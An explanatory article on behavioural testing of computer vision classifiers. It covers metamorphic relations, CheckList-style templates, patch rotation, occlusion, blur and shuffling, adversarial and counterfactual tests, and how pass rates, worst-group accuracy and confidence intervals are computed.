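# Behavioural testing of computer vision models with generated test cases

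## What is a behavioural test, and what does benchmark accuracy leave out?

Behavioural testing evaluates a computer vision model by its outputs alone. A tester states in advance what the model should output for an image, then checks whether it does. The method comes from software engineering. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted it for language models in *Beyond Accuracy*, under the name CheckList. Others have since applied it to images, where a program can generate thousands of test cases by altering existing photographs or producing new ones. Most of that work concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cougar" or "pier". Behavioural testing supplements the usual score for these models, a single accuracy figure on a benchmark.

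### Held-out accuracy

To score a classifier, researchers run it on labelled images that it never saw in training and report the share it labels correctly. The best-known images come from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs. From 2010, an annual contest used a part of ImageNet with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million images, and all entrants used the same training data and the same held-out test set. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning top-5 error, the share of images whose label is missing from the model's five best guesses: 28.2% in 2010, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person's error on the same task is about 5%. Researchers still use the benchmark, and top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, remains the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according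 to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). EVA-02, the strongest of the ten models compared in that paper, reaches 91.3%.

Let S be the test set, x an image in it, y the label of x, and f the model. The test error is the fraction of images in S for which f(x) ≠ y, and accuracy is one minus the error. Test error is used to estimate the error on all the images the model might ever meet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this estimate by collecting 10,000 new images, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across the models of the day, with the best one dropping from 83% to 72%, but the order of the models hardly changed. Accuracy on the original test set was thus a good guide to which of two models was better, but it overestimated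 how often either would be right on new images, even those gathered in nearly the same way.

The older complaint about held-out accuracy is that the test set shares the biases of the training data. Usually both are drawn at random from one pool, so any accidental regularities in the pool appear in both. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the effect with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind. When they moved the shapes to the other corners, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the location and ignored the shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. Shape,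 location and pixel count all give the right answers on data from the original pool, so no amount of that data can show which rule a network has learned.

A rule like this, which works on the benchmark but fails elsewhere, is called a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

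A network can pick up regularities that people do not see or think to look for. In one experiment, a network had to identify which of three large web collections a photograph came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 45.4% for twenty human experts and 33% for guessing. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) re-examines the experiment and attributes most of the network's success to faint traces that resizing leaves in images of different original resolution. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the pictures by content instead, the collections became nearly indistinguishable, which weakens the claim that they differ much in what they depict.

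Testing is needed to find out which shortcuts a current model has, because an accuracy figure would not show them. In the well-known Waterbirds dataset, the training photographs pair water birds with water and land birds with land. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that three widely used models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up this pairing at all. By contrast, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that falsely detected an object in 56 to 65% of controlled images that kept only the object's usual surroundings or cues.

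The other standard complaint is that an average does not say where a model fails. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, the part on which most papers report accuracy, and marked features such as legible text or a toy standing in for the real thing. Their data make the complaint concrete. On images with a single correct label, two of their models are almost level:

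| Images | Number | SigLIP | EffNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All single-label images | 31,448 | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Drawings, toys and other renditions | 410 | 84.9% | 79.0% |
| Objects identifiable only by reading text | 284 | 95.4% | 82.0% |

A buyer who looked at the first row would pick EffNetV2, which leads slightly. For sorting photographs of packaged goods, that could well be a mistake, because EffNetV2 trails by 13 points there. The average barely reflects this gap because the groups are small. If EffNetV2 got all 410 renditions wrong, its overall score would fall by only about one point. A slice is a group of inputs that share a feature people can name, and a model's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the slice where it does worst. *Vision Checklist* (Du, Legastelois and colleagues, 2022), one of the first attempts to bring CheckList's approach to images, cites the finding that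 large networks can combine a high average with a low worst-group accuracy, and concludes that a single aggregate is not enough.

Reading through individual errors helps less than one might hope, because many of them come from wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues count about 12% of the original ImageNet labels as wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels over the validation set and examined the 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Among the images that the relabelling could decide, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were what one would expect of a universal failure, a correctly labelled picture of one object in which no model could name anything present.

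### Test cases, and how to do without labels

A test case is an input image together with an expectation, a rule for deciding whether the model's output passes. A benchmark image with its label is therefore a test case too. In a behavioural test, the tester also selects or makes the images so that a failure indicates a specific problem, and the expectation can be something other than a label. The failure rate summarises the results as the share of test cases that do not meet the expectation.

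In software engineering, black-box testing means testing a program using only its inputs and outputs. The same black-box tests can therefore be run on vision models with different designs, and on commercial models whose training data and inner workings are secret. However, a failed test does not show where in the model the fault lies.

Testing a model on new images requires knowing the right answers, which people have already been paid to supply for a benchmark. Software engineers call whatever decides whether an output is correct an oracle, and the lack of one is the oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way round it. Suppose a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads returns a route of length 34 from c to a. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that no shorter route exists. But the tester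 can run the program again from a to c. The shortest distance must be the same in both directions, so if the two answers differ, at least one is wrong.

The rule that links the two runs is called a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂)), meaning that whenever the inputs stand in relation R_i, the outputs should stand in relation R_o. For a classifier, R_i might be "x₂ is the mirror image of x₁" and R_o "the two labels are equal". Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, report that a classifier distributed with PyTorch, a popular software library, labelled a photograph "white shark" and its mirror image "washbasin". A script can find such a case among a million unlabelled photographs, so the method is attractive where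 labels are scarce or expensive, as in underwater robotics, the setting of *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026).

Checking a relation between two outputs gives weaker evidence than checking an output against a known answer, and the result can mislead whether the model passes or fails. A model that calls the shark a washbasin both times passes. Cho and colleagues measured how often the relation and the correctness of the original answer disagree, using about 560,000 tests of three language models, built from 36 relations. In roughly 27% of the tests, the relation held although the original answer was wrong. In about 11%, it failed although the original answer was right, and these failures revealed an inconsistency that checking only the original answer would have missed.

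They also examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed the input too much or too little, such as a "typo" that turned "capital" into "apitpul". Arithmetic avoids this problem because a relation like x² = (−x)² is exact, so any program that violates it has a bug. With text and images, someone has to judge whether an alteration preserves the meaning. A mirrored shark is still a shark, but a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9. Because some image alterations are much safer than others, the percentages for language models may not carry over to vision.

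### CheckList

To make testing systematic, Ribeiro and colleagues start from a table whose rows are capabilities, the things a model should be able to handle, and whose columns are types of test. For language, they suggest ten capabilities to begin with, including vocabulary, negation, robustness to typos, the order of events in time, and fairness. For each cell, the tester asks whether that type of test would make sense for that capability. The table is a reminder of what people would otherwise forget to try, and contains no tests itself.

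The columns hold three types. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled examples that checks one basic ability, much as a programmer's unit test checks one function. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not matter and expects the same prediction. A directional test changes the input in a way that should matter and expects the prediction to move in a stated direction. Each has a counterpart for images:

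| Test type | Example from CheckList | Image counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor" should come out positive or neutral | A plain photograph of one dog should come out as "dog" |
| Invariance | Changing the city named in a tweet should not change its sentiment | Mirroring a photograph should not change its label |
| Directional | Adding "You are lame" should not make the sentiment more positive | Adding a separate object should raise the number of objects a detector finds |

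The directional image test comes from Ahuja and colleagues. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) has a stricter version for medical images, detect(I) ⊆ detect(I′). If the tester adds an independent region to an image I to make I′, the program should still find everything it found in I. For an ordinary classifier, the tester could paint over half of the dog in an image and require that the model's confidence in "dog" not go up. Directional tests often need some tolerance. In the sentiment tests, a score that moved the wrong way counted as a failure only if it moved by more than 0.1.

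Only minimum functionality tests need labels, and CheckList gets those cheaply by means of templates. One of its templates reads "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The tester writes a list of fillers for each slot, say

- "didn't", "don't" and "can't say I" for the negation;
- "love", "like", "enjoy" and "admire" for the positive verb;
- "food", "flight", "service", "crew" and "seat" for the thing.

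The program then forms every combination of the lists' entries, their Cartesian product, which gives 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 sentences. The tester decides only once that a negated positive verb makes a complaint, and so labels all 60 "negative". A sixth noun would add 12 more sentences.

The regular construction also makes the result easier to interpret. If a model gets all 20 sentences with "can't say I" wrong and no others, its failure rate is 33%, and sorting the failures by slot shows which phrase is responsible. If the tester had written only two or three sentences by hand, all with "didn't", the model would have passed. CheckList can also use a language model to suggest words for a gap such as "I really ___ the flight", which the tester then sorts into positive, negative and neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues used tests of this kind to expose basic failures in commercial sentiment models.

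### From words to patches

Templates work for language because a sentence consists of separate words. A tester can replace "food" with "flight" without changing any other word, and anyone who reads English knows what the new sentence means before running the model. Pixels can't be swapped in the same way. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a size many classifiers take, has 50,176 of them. Changing one makes no noticeable difference, and the things a tester would like to swap, such as the grass behind a cow, cover thousands of pixels with a ragged border. To move the cow to a beach, the tester must cut it out, paste it in and match the lighting, or the model may react to the seam. Du and colleagues replaced backgrounds by hand for some of their tests and note that this takes too long for large datasets.

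For the rest, they rotated, covered, blurred or shuffled patches, which are small squares of the image. The idea of dividing an image into patches comes from the design of the models, and how a model responds to an altered patch depends on which of the two main designs it has.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine the responses over wider and wider areas. Since the same filter passes over every position, a pattern that moves within the image produces the same response in a new place. The design therefore assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

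*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which adapts a design made for text. A transformer uses an operation called attention to relate every unit of its input to every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of units. If each pixel were a unit, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would produce about 2.5 billion pairs. The model therefore first cuts the image into square patches. An image of height H and width W with patches of side P has N = HW/P² patches, so the same photograph with 16-pixel patches has 196, in a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, adds a second learned vector that stands for the patch's position, and then treats the patches as a language model treats words.

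Attention can link opposite corners of the picture from the first layer on, but the model needs many examples to learn which patches are neighbours. When trained on ImageNet alone, the early vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After training on 303 million images, the largest reached 88.55% accuracy, level with or slightly ahead of the best convolutional network of the time.

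Altering one square of the grid changes exactly one of a vision transformer's 196 input units, which is the closest image equivalent of swapping a word in a sentence. In a convolutional network, filters overlap the border of the altered square and respond to the artificial edge as they would to any other edge. Shuffling the patches also affects the two differently, because a transformer's only explicit information about a patch's location is the position vector, whereas a convolutional network has the layout of the image built into every layer.

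Patches resemble words in how a model processes them, but not in meaning. They are 16 pixels wide to limit the computation that attention requires, and the grid is placed without regard to the image's content, so one patch may hold half an ear and some sky. A program can rotate or cover any number of patches without understanding the picture, which makes the tests easy to generate. But while the meaning of a sentence with a replaced word determines what the model should output, someone still has to judge whether a picture of a cougar shows a cougar after half its patches are rotated. Du and colleagues ask testers to write down this judgement before generating any tests, as an explicit hypothesis that the label still applies after a given alteration at a given strength.

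## How does a patch-based checklist turn one image into many test cases?

Du and colleagues' Vision Checklist starts from a written hypothesis, such as that a photograph keeps its true label when half of its patches, chosen at random, are rotated. The tester takes a labelled photograph, say of a cougar, and cuts it into patches. A program selects and rotates some of them, reassembles the picture and runs the model on it. Under the hypothesis, the correct label is still "cougar", so the model passes if it gives that label and fails if it gives any other. The program repeats this for every source image and reports the pass rate.

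```
inputs: model f, labelled images S, operator T,
        share of patches p, required pass rate q

passes = 0
for each image x with label y in S:
    cut x into N patches
    selected = pick each patch with probability p
    x' = T(x, selected)      # rotate, occlude, blur or shuffle
    if f(x') = y: passes = passes + 1
    save selected and f(x')
pass rate = passes / number of images in S
the hypothesis holds if pass rate >= q
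```

Applying four operators, each at ten values of p, to ten thousand photographs gives 400,000 test cases. Nobody has to label them, because each one keeps the label of its source photograph. *A framework for the automation of testing computer vision systems* (Wotawa, Klampfl and Jahaj, 2021) describes the same method for vision software in general, expanding a small starting suite of test cases by applying every operator to every image in it.

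A single photograph divided into 196 patches can produce 2¹⁹⁶, or about 10⁵⁹, variants, because each patch can be either selected or not. But variants of one cougar photograph only show how the model handles that cougar, so after the first few it is usually better to add source images than more variants.

### The four operators

Let the image be a sequence of patches x = (x₁, …, x_N) and let M be the set of selected positions. Every operator leaves the patches outside M as they were. For a position i in M, the new patch x′ᵢ is

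- **rotate:** xᵢ turned by an angle θᵢ;
- **occlude:** a blank square, x′ᵢ = 0;
- **blur:** patch i of a copy of the image that the program has shrunk and enlarged again;
- **shuffle:** x′ᵢ = x_π(i), where π is a random reordering of the positions in M.

These definitions leave several settings open, including the angle for rotation. A square patch turned by a multiple of 90° fits back into its place, but any other angle leaves corners to fill. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) draws the angle for each patch at random from 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Because 0° is one of the options, about a quarter of the patches do not change.

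For occlusion, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, black out the patch by setting all its pixel values to zero. They measure the strength of the test by the share of patches lost, so dropping 100 of 196 patches is a 51% loss. The strength of a blur depends on how far the program shrinks the image. Shrinking it by a factor of four in each direction and then enlarging it back leaves a 256-pixel patch with only 16 pixels' worth of detail.

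Shuffling is unusual because it moves the patches without changing their contents. Qin and colleagues point out that, for a vision transformer, this is equivalent to keeping the patches in place and shuffling the position vectors that the model adds to them. How much shuffling disrupts an image depends on the patch size. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained a convolutional network, ResNet-50, to identify the source of generated images after shuffling. It reached 99.43% accuracy with patches of 32 by 32 pixels and 92.49% with patches of 8 by 8. Because the network was trained on shuffled images, these figures measure how much useful information survives shuffling, and a classifier trained only on intact images could do much worse. *CODI* (2026) still uses shuffling and occlusion to stress-test new vision transformers. For shuffling, it varies the number of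 patches from 1, which leaves the image intact, to 196.

The test patches also need to line up with the model's patches, so Qin and colleagues make the side of each test patch a multiple of the model's patch side. Otherwise, a rotated test patch would cover parts of several input units, and the comparison with swapping a word would no longer hold.

The original size of the photograph also matters. Du and colleagues took some of their source images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. If a tester enlarges one to 224 by 224, a patch 16 pixels wide covers little more than two original pixels in each direction. Rotating or blurring that patch changes almost nothing, so a high pass rate would be due more to the mildness of the test than to the quality of the model.

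### Selecting the patches

In the random test, the program selects each patch independently with probability p, so the number of selected patches varies from image to image. If the image has N patches, the mean is Np and the standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)). For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels divided into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, with p = 50%, the mean is 98 and the standard deviation is √49 = 7. About 95% of images will have between 84 and 112 altered patches, or 43% to 57% of the picture.

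This spread averages out over thousands of images, but it causes more trouble when p is low. At p = 5%, the mean is 9.8 and the standard deviation is 3.1, so one image may have five altered patches and another fifteen. Naseer and colleagues avoid this variation by dropping a fixed number of patches. They also repeat the random test five times with different selections and report the mean.

For the central and outer tests, the tester chooses patches by position instead of at random, assuming that the middle of a photograph usually matters more to its label than the edges. To check this, the tester alters only the central patches, then only the outer ones, and compares the pass rates. The comparison is fair only if both regions have about the same area. In a 14 by 14 grid, an inner block of 8 by 8 has 64 patches and the rest of the image has 132. If the model then fails more often on the outer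 test, the edges may be important, or the test may just have altered twice as much of the picture. An inner block of 10 by 10 has 100 patches and leaves 96 in the border, so any large difference in the pass rate must come from something other than area.

This effect may not come from importance alone. A black block of 10 by 10 patches makes a single hole 160 pixels wide, which can hide a whole animal, whereas 100 random patches would leave parts of the head, legs and tail visible. Adding the random test with 100 patches as a third condition helps because it destroys the same area without concentrating the damage.

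The assumption about the centre also fails for any photograph with its subject off to one side. Naseer and colleagues therefore select patches by content. They use DINO, a vision transformer that separates objects from their backgrounds well despite being trained without object outlines, and drop the patches that carry the top Q% of the foreground information. Half of that information may sit in a tenth of the pixels, so the tester again has to track the area removed. *CODI* ranks patches by the attention they receive inside a transformer, which requires access to the transformer's internals.

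### Tests that need more than patches

Du and colleagues list six test types, and only some of them use the operators above.

| Test type | Uses the patch operators? | What the tester needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random patches | Yes | Its output |
| Central and outer patches | Yes | Its output |
| Adversarial examples | No | Gradients |
| Counterfactual infilling | No | Gradients |
| Replaced backgrounds | No | Its output |
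| Visual explanations | Yes, to check the explanation | Gradients for some tools, only outputs for others |

An adversarial example is an image that looks almost the same as the original but gets a different label from the model. Du and colleagues make theirs by projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J)).

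J is the model's loss, which grows as the model's answer moves away from the true label. The gradient ∇J gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The method takes a small step α in that direction, then the projection Π pulls the image back if any pixel has moved more than a set amount ε from its original value, and the process repeats. In one example from Du and colleagues, the model ends up labelling the cougar a "lion".

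The tester needs the model's structure and weights to compute the gradient, so *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) classes PGD as a white-box attack. The program optimises the test images against the model under test, so each model gets different images. Two models' pass rates at the same ε are still comparable, even though they come from different images. Some slower attacks use only output labels. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) uses one that starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping the label wrong throughout. A tester could do the same with a commercial model, but it would take many queries.

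Counterfactual infilling asks which part of an image the model depends on, and what happens when something else takes its place. Du and colleagues use an algorithm from Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. A mask z has a 1 for every pixel to keep and a 0 for every pixel to replace, and the altered image is

φ(x, z) = z ⊙ x + (1 − z) ⊙ x̂,

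where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and x̂ holds the replacement pixels. The algorithm searches for a small region that is enough to keep the model's confidence in the label high, or a small region whose replacement brings it down. It learns a probability of replacement for each pixel by following gradients, which is why the classifier has to be differentiable. The search took about a minute per image on one graphics processor in 2018, so 10,000 images would have needed a week.

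The choice of filling, x̂, matters a great deal. Chang and colleagues compared simple fillings, such as the average colour, a blur or random noise, with fillings from generative models that continue the surrounding texture. The simple ones tended to produce artefacts, and the region identified as important more often extended outside the object. They mainly argue that a classifier's response to a grey smudge is poor evidence of how it responds to real pictures. Du and colleagues nevertheless mention Gaussian sampling and blurring as ways to fill the region, which would defeat much of the method's purpose. Their test also has a less definite expected result than the others. An image may keep its label or acquire a new one after infilling, so a person has to look at it before the result can be counted as a pass or a failure.

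To replace a background, the tester needs the outline of the object but no access to the model. Du and colleagues did some of this by hand and otherwise used Waterbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes that dataset as birds cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto scenes from another. In the training images, 95% of the water birds appear over water and 95% of the land birds over land. In the test images, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so a model that relies on the scenery will do badly on half of them. Drawing the outlines is slow but only has to be done once. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) comes with scripts that let anyone choose other backgrounds or change the size of the groups.

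Visual explanations are heat maps of the regions that contributed most to a prediction. Du and colleagues use tools including Grad-CAM, which computes the maps from gradients, and LIME, which hides parts of the image and measures how the output changes. The hypothesis is that altering patches in low-contribution regions should rarely change the label, while altering patches in high-contribution regions should often change it. A program could check both predictions with the ordinary operators, provided that the two regions are equal in area. However, if altering a low-contribution region changes the label, the fault may lie in the heat map rather than the model. Du and colleagues mainly suggest that users judge whether the highlighted regions make sense, which is useful for finding ideas but gives no pass rate.

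### Templates, sweeps and chains

In a Vision Checklist template, the user fills in p and q in the claim "rotating a random p% of the patches leaves q% of the images with their original label." The program then generates the images and checks the claim.

q is easy to misread because the label could be the one people would give or the one the model gives. Du and colleagues first state their hypothesis about the picture, that its true meaning survives the rotation, and then measure the model. Suppose a tester sets p to 50 and q to 90, and the model labels 84% of the altered images correctly. Rotation may have confused the model. People might also fail to recognise some of the images, as Qin and colleagues think likely for heavily altered ones. Or the model may have been right on only 85% of the originals, in which case rotation lowered its accuracy by one percentage point. The tester can easily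 check the last possibility by also running the test at p = 0, but can separate the first two only by showing the altered images to people.

The result of testing at a single value of p depends heavily on the value chosen. Two models that both pass at 25% may differ at 40%. Sweeping p from 0 to 100% reveals such differences and shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses suddenly. When sweeping, it helps to draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each patch and reuse it at every p, altering the patch whenever its number is below p. The patches altered at 30% then include all those altered at 20%, so a new failure comes from the added damage and not from a different random selection of patches.

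At the highest occlusion levels, it becomes doubtful that the model should still return the original label. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) states the general condition that a change must be strong enough to reveal weaknesses but must leave the image in its category. At 100% occlusion the picture is black, and a model that still answered "cougar" would be guessing. Wotawa and colleagues use two kinds of operator to handle this. Their system should return the old result after a mild change and an error message after a severe one, such as a black image caused by a broken lamp. This suits the industrial inspection system they had in mind, but a standard ImageNet classifier can only answer with one of its 1,000 labels, so a tester would have to treat low confidence as the error message.

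No simple formula finds the point where the expectation should change. Wotawa and colleagues tried a common measure of structural similarity, which runs from 0 for completely different images to 1 for identical ones. In a trial with five photographs, an object detector got nearly everything right in a distorted street scene that scored 0.00 but recognised only one object in a flipped picture that scored 0.05.

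Testers can also chain templates, for example by rotating patches and then occluding some. Real images often have several problems at once, and a model that handles each one alone may fail when they occur together. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* combines several geometric changes in one image for this reason.

With patch operators, though, the settings of a chain can be misleading. Suppose the program rotates a random half of the 196 patches and then blacks out half, chosen independently. About a quarter of the patches get both treatments, and their rotation can't be seen. Roughly 98 patches end up black, 49 are selected for rotation and stay visible, and 49 are untouched, so the chain mostly tests occlusion, with some rotation added.

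Whether the order matters depends on the operators. Rotation and occlusion give the same result in either order, as long as the selections are fixed beforehand. Order does matter for shuffling and occlusion, because blacking out the centre and then shuffling scatters black squares across the image, while shuffling first leaves a black block in the middle.

The number of combinations grows quickly. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) consider three operators, each with six levels of severity including "no change". If the order of the operators doesn't matter, that gives 6³ = 216 tests per image. One changes nothing, 15 use a single operator, 75 use two and 125 use all three. If the order matters, a pair can be applied in two orders and a triple in six, which gives 1 + 15 + 2 × 75 + 6 × 125 = 916. For 10,000 images, even the 216 unordered tests take over two million runs of the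 model.

If the operators acted independently, most of these runs would be unnecessary. A model that is right on 90% of images after one change and 80% after another should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% after both. This works only if the model gets nearly all the unaltered images right, since otherwise its original errors count twice. A tester can check for independence by running the pairs and comparing the results with these products. Arif and colleagues train a second, small model on the results of tests with at most two operators to predict the results with three or four. On five tasks, four of them visual, the predictions for whole groups of tests were mostly within 7 percentage points of the actual results, and the method needed 60 to 80% fewer runs. The largest error, 10.9 points, came where all three changes were strong. Their changes, such as contrast, blur and zoom, affect the whole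 image. Patch operators hide one another's effects, so their combined results may be harder to predict from pairs.

### Four demands on an evaluation

Du and colleagues begin their paper with four properties that any model evaluation should have: faithfulness, sufficiency, necessity and identifiability. They take several of these from *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), a tool for analysing the errors of language models. The four properties vary in quality, and Vision Checklist does not always meet them.

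Faithfulness means that another team with the same hypothesis should get the same error rates and the same kinds of error. This is a sound requirement, but harder to meet than it looks. Wu and colleagues gave experts the same description of a type of error from a published analysis and asked them to find all the cases. The experts' selections ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend precise descriptions, such as "longer than 20 tokens" instead of "long".

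"50% patch rotation" is too vague a description for anyone to repeat the test exactly. Du and colleagues do not state the patch size, the rotation angles, the blur factor or the extent of the central region, so their tests cannot be repeated exactly from the paper alone. They promised to make their source code open, which would supply all four details. Qin and colleagues need only a few numbers to specify a test that replaces the centre of an image with patches from its border. They give the image size (384 by 384), the patch size (16), the number of patches (576) and the rows and columns to replace (7 to 18), which cover a quarter of the image.

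Sufficiency means drawing source images from everything available, including the training set, the validation set, the test set and data of an unfamiliar kind. Du and colleagues justify this by citing Wu and colleagues for the claim that an evaluation on a small subset finds only 5 to 10% of the errors. Wu and colleagues actually surveyed ten studies in which researchers had read through 50 to 200 errors by hand, and found that such samples often covered less than 5% of all the errors. This is a good reason to have a program examine every error, but it does not imply that a held-out test set is too small, let alone that one should add training images to it.

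Adding training images may make the pass rate too high, because a model's predicted label tends to change less often when those images are altered slightly than when other images are. Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that an outsider can often use this difference to tell whether an image was in the training set. They used small rotations, shifts and random noise, which are similar to the checklist's operators.

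The bias could be large because training sets are so much bigger than test sets. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, so 96% of the source images in a pooled test would be familiar. With hypothetical pass rates of 90% on those and 70% on the new ones, the pooled rate would be 89%, which would almost completely hide the weaker result. The real gap may be smaller, since Choquette-Choo and colleagues used at most 30,000 training images and found that the effect shrank as the training set grew. Reporting the two groups separately would avoid this problem. Training images are still worth testing, because a failure on an altered version of an image the model was trained on is hard to excuse.

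Necessity means looking at a model's successes as well as its errors. Wu and colleagues give an example from a model that answers questions about a passage of text. When a question asked for a person, the model sometimes named the wrong person from the passage. There were 192 errors of this general kind, 5.7% of the total, and several experts had concluded that the model was easily distracted by other names. But when Wu and colleagues counted the successes too, they found that distractors were not a special weakness, since the model was exactly right on 79% of questions with such distractors in the passage, compared with 68% of all questions.

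They then deleted the distracting name in the 192 failed cases, and the model answered 48% of them correctly. So distractors caused many of the individual errors, although the model usually answered correctly despite them. A patch-based checklist can make the same comparison with little extra work, since it has the unaltered version of every image and a record of every pass. It should use them to separate images that the model got right before the alteration from those it got wrong from the start.

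Identifiability is the least clear of the four. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Du and colleagues turn this into a rule that one hypothesis must not correspond to two different sets of outputs. If the rule is taken literally, their own random test breaks it every time, because a second run selects different patches and some of the predictions change. If the tester saves the random seed, the second run selects the same patches and an ordinary classifier satisfies the rule automatically, so the rule adds hardly anything to faithfulness.

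It would be more useful, and closer to the statistical meaning, to require that the results single out one explanation, which pass rates on altered patches often do not. If a model misses a cougar when the centre of the image is blacked out, it may have needed the face or it may have reacted to the black squares, and the failure rate is the same either way. To tell these explanations apart, the tester needs another test for which they predict different results, such as covering the same patches with a different filling.

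## How are thousands of passes and failures summarised?

A checklist run produces one record per test case, containing the source image, the operator and its settings, and the model's label before and after the change. Testers condense these records into a few percentages, which often differ because they measure different things.

Suppose a tester rotates patches in 1,000 labelled images. The model labels 900 of them correctly before rotation, 810 after, and 795 both times.

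| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 795 | 105 | 900 |
| Wrong before | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

Three of the five main measures can be worked out from these counts. The other two need more data.

| Measure | Question | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate over all images | How often is the model right on altered images? | 810/1,000 = 81.0% |
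| Pass rate over images first right | How often does a right answer survive the change? | 795/900 = 88.3% |
| Share of predictions unchanged | How often does the label stay the same, right or wrong? | Between 79.5% and 88.0% |
| Curve of pass rate against strength | How does the pass rate fall as the change gets stronger? | Needs several strengths |
| Worst-group accuracy | How well does the model do on its weakest slice? | Needs slices |

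The second measure leaves out the images that the model got wrong before rotation. Dividing 81 by 90 overestimates it, at 90%, because the 15 images that became right offset 15 of the 105 that became wrong. Rotation is unlikely to have made those 15 easier to recognise. The model probably gave two labels nearly equal scores on them, and it may have done the same on some of the 105.

The share of unchanged predictions is a range here because the model may have given two different wrong labels to some of the 85 images it misclassified both times. This measure can be calculated without the correct labels, but it counts a repeated mistake as a pass.

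Comparing models on the images that each got right before rotation can favour the weaker one. A model that starts with only 700 right answers probably got the easy images right, and those may also be easier to get right after rotation. It is fairer to compare the models on the images that both got right at first.

Du and colleagues plot pass rates against the share of altered patches for a vision transformer and a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and find the transformer more robust. Averaging each curve makes models easy to rank, and the mean corruption error used with ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, is a summary of this kind. However, an average doesn't show the shape of the curve. Suppose model A passes 90, 88, 84, 50 and 18% of tests when 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the patches are altered, and model B passes 90, 78, 66, 54 and 42%. Both average 66%, but A is the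 better choice for a camera with a few specks of dirt on the lens, and B for one whose lens is mostly covered.

Du and colleagues grouped the Waterbirds images by bird and background and found high average accuracy but relatively low worst-group accuracy. Measured worst-group accuracy tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several estimates. If a model's true pass rate is 81% in each of 20 slices of 50 images, the lowest measured pass rate will typically be about 70% by chance alone.

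### Margins of error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger population. For a pass rate p on n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the example, this is √(0.81 × 0.19/1,000) = 0.0124. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.4 percentage points, either side of the pass rate, so it runs from 78.6% to 83.4%.

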